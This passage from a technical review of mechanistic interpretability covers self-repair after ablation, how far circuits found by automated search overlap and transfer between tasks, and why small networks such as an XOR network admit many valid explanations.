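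Later attention layers and MLPs both compensated for the ablated layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response came more from attention after early ablations and more from MLPs after late ones. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from MLPs lowering the top token's score less than usual.

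Wang and colleagues suggested that the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues later found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. Dropout may still encourage backups in GPT-2, but a model can develop them without it.

### Repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads and looked for self-repair on ordinary text. For each head, they selected the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. Many late heads in several model families showed some repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

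Some of this repair occurred in heads with no attention layer or MLP after them. The cause was the final layer normalisation. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides what remains by a smaller number and all the other contributions grow. If $S$ is the scale before the ablation and $S'$ the scale after it, then for such a head

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

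Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect changes by −0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The new logit is (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, so normalisation alone has repaired 0.19. On average, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because the ratios for single tokens can be extreme.

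This part of the disagreement is a side effect of the experiment. A researcher can remove it by holding the normalisation scale fixed, or reduce it by avoiding zero ablation. Zero ablation of one head in Pythia-160M lowered the scale on every token studied, while resample ablation lowered it on 91% of tokens.

MLPs do part of the repair, but their part is hard to draw in a diagram. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, a single neuron made up for 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Often such neurons had been lowering the correct token's score and lowered it less after the ablation. However, different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most for head 10.11 on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

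The name "Backup Name Mover" may also be misleading. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads copy names in ordinary text even when nothing is ablated. The heads also start copying names on the name task when they receive the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. One possible explanation is that many heads can copy names, and the first to do so removes the signal that would have prompted the others. If so, "backup" describes what happened in one experiment, and the heads' function is to copy names. This explanation doesn't seem to apply to every kind of head. Rushing and Nanda saw no clear repair of previous-token or induction heads, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

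### Corrections in an ordinary run

Later components can counteract earlier ones even when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what consecutive layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers wrote in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, but layers further apart did not. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent early in training and had appeared by the 21% mark.

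The second layer responds directly to the first. The next layer opposed a layer's output more strongly when the researchers doubled it, and wrote along the missing direction when they removed it, especially early in the model. This would appear as self-repair in an ablation experiment, but Patrawala and colleagues caution that the response to complete removal may have a separate cause.

The correction is also selective. Using the layer's derivatives, they found that it almost completely reverses some directions of the earlier output and strengthens others. They propose that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this.

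GPT-2 and Phi models don't show the pattern, so direct attribution and ablation may disagree more in newer models than the GPT-2 studies suggest. But the cosine similarity between whole vectors doesn't show how much of the correct token's score is reversed, so researchers would have to measure that separately.

### Which effect is the true one?

Rushing and Nanda point out that the "true effect" of a repaired component is unclear. When the head has a backup, I think the question is badly posed, because both measurements are correct. The direct effect is what the head contributed on this run, and the total effect is what the output would lose without it. Ablating both the head and its backup would lower the logit difference by the full 2 points, which confirms that the answer depends on one or the other. When later components erase most of the head's output, it is wrong to call the head responsible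 for 2 points of the final answer, because most of what it wrote never reached the end.

The disagreement matters most for automated searches, which usually rank components by total effect. Such a search can drop a head and then keep its backup, as in an OR circuit. Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair is often harmless, because finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component is important, and a few components are usually far more important than the rest. The search can still misclassify borderline components.

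### Different edges, same computation

Evidence about connections can also conflict with evidence about function for whole circuits. If ACDC finds different edges for two sets of prompts, a researcher may conclude that the model handles the two sets differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this inference with their copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word.

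The words came from one of four bands, defined by how often they occur in the model's training data, or from a control mixture of all four. The task stayed the same and only the rarity of the words changed. Running ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.366, while circuits from the same band, found with newly drawn words, had an overlap of 0.385. Across the five models, the gap between these two kinds of overlap was 0.013 to 0.032, which was statistically reliable but about the size of the ordinary variation between repeated runs.

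To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy in every condition. If the edges found only for rare words raised accuracy by 50 percentage points on rare words and by an average of 47 points in the other conditions, the ratio would be 94%, meaning the edges help almost as much there. The measured ratios ranged from 81.4% in the smallest model to 97.0% in the largest.

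Other tests supported the same conclusion. Only 1% to 2% of the band-specific edges were stable across repeated runs. Edges shared by most of the bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest, and swapping activations between bands gave no sign of separate computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

A result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a real difference. One check used small transformers trained to follow two rules: copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised pair. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the circuit comparison detected the difference. The tests could still miss a difference between token positions or between features inside one component.

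Circuits didn't always transfer fully between frequency bands either. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger, which may explain the asymmetry. The asymmetry didn't recur consistently when the researchers repeated the study on subject-verb agreement.

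Different lists of edges do not necessarily mean different mechanisms. More than one set of edges can be enough for the task, so each list may be correct.

### Shared components, different functions

The opposite inference, from shared components to a shared algorithm, is also common. Li and Subramani note that earlier work makes this inference, and cite a study which found that the circuits for the name task and a task about coloured objects share 78% of their heads. But two circuits may share a component simply because every task needs it.

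Consistency and specificity are separate properties of a circuit. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task. It is specific if removing it harms performance on that task more than removing other tasks' circuits does.

Circuits of heads and whole MLPs were consistent but showed only a small average difference in damage, at most 5.4 percentage points with either search method. The difference was much larger for circuits of neurons, 29.4 and 26.8 points with the two methods, but these circuits had little consistency. Learned features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons, so smaller or more interpretable units didn't provide both consistency and a large difference in damage.

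In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text, and the other two attended to whichever words mattered for the current task. Labels such as "addition head" would be wrong for these components, even though they appear in the addition circuit.

For most tasks, ablating the components found only in that task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, so it failed to isolate what was specific to the task. Addition was the exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

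### Overlap and transfer

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, compared overlap with performance directly. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols, then learned a mask over its activations for each operation. Five of the operations are:

- Copy leaves the string as it is.
- Repeat writes it twice.
- Reverse writes it backwards.
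- Swap exchanges the first and last symbols.
- Shift moves the first symbol to the end.

They ran each circuit alone on the other operations, with these results:

| Circuits compared | Jaccard overlap | Accuracy of the first circuit on the second operation | Accuracy of the second circuit on the first operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse and swap | 0.42 | 1% | 27% |
| Swap and shift | 0.38 | 7% | 0% |
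| Reverse and shift | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Repeat and copy | 0.27 | 90% | 0% |

The pair of circuits with the lowest overlap has by far the best transfer, though only in one direction. The repeat circuit, which can write a string twice, can also write it once, but the copy circuit can't write it twice. So overlap is a poor guide to whether one circuit can perform another's task, and a single symmetric number can't show that transfer works in only one direction.

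The test may underestimate how well the copy circuit transfers to swap prompts. When Mondorf and colleagues ran the circuit on a swap prompt, they kept the ablated activations at their averages from copy prompts, which may have favoured copying. At positions where the two operations give different symbols, the circuit's faithfulness to the full model on swap prompts was only 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

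A circuit combining the components of the repeat and reverse circuits was 78% accurate at an operation called echo, which writes only the last symbol twice. Alone, the repeat circuit was 6% accurate and the reverse circuit was 0% accurate. What a set of components does therefore depends on which other components are active, so the same components can serve different functions in two circuits. Head 9.1 in the number and month tasks may be an example. Shared components are a reason to look for a shared function, but establishing one requires an experiment on the function.

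### Several explanations of one network

Better search and better functional tests might eventually leave a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to try a very large number of explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the XOR of two inputs.

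They searched in two orders. The first, which they call "where-then-what", finds a circuit and then interprets it, as Lan and colleagues do and as anyone does who labels a circuit from ACDC:

1. List every possible circuit, run each alone, and keep those that always give the right answer. There were 85.
2. For each circuit, label every neuron with a logic gate that fits its activations and is consistent with the labels of the neurons feeding it. On average, 535.8 sets of labels passed, or 45,543 for all the circuits together.

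The same neuron can be given different labels. For example, if its activation is the sum of the two inputs, it is 0 when both are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. The neuron computes OR if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, and AND if it is between 1 and 2. Each choice of cutoff limits the labels available in the next layer, but many combinations remain.

The reverse order, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that implement it, as interchange interventions do. Many algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first is true or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues tried to match two algorithms to the network and found 159 matches that passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm.

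As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first order and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. The larger totals for the first order are undercounts because the researchers tested only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between algorithm and neurons. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

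Some of this ambiguity comes from the criteria. A circuit passed if it gave the right final answers, even if its numerical output differed from the full network's. The labels also had to be logic gates, so the neuron that adds its inputs could be labeled OR or AND but not "sum", the description that fits it best. But the swapping test in the second order is stricter, and it didn't produce a unique answer either.

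How far the result extends to language models is uncertain. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each. Bayat Makou and colleagues see their results as evidence that the problem persists in Pythia models. Those results support the claim that many circuits can pass the tests, but they don't show that several algorithms fit a language model equally well, because the circuits seemed to do the same computation.

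### Stricter criteria or several explanations

One response is to set stricter requirements for an explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation. It is also hard to see why one extra neuron should disqualify an otherwise good account. They consider a fuller version of causal abstraction more promising, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They also mention a proposal from cognitive neuroscience to trust explanations that pass many different kinds of test. Neither approach has yet been shown to leave only one explanation.

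The other response is to accept several explanations if researchers can use them to predict and control the network equally well. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. Méloux and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues rely partly on this view to defend learned directions that let researchers predict and change a model's behaviour.

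This is reasonable where the explanations give the same predictions for every experiment that matters for the purpose. But two circuits that each compute XOR perfectly may give different predictions for ablating a neuron that only one of them contains. If the purpose is to disable a behaviour, finding one sufficient circuit is not enough, because another may still produce it.

The question of which circuit computes XOR may have no unique answer, because all 85 circuits are present in the same network. A researcher can still run the network to determine whether its output changes when a particular neuron takes its value from another input.
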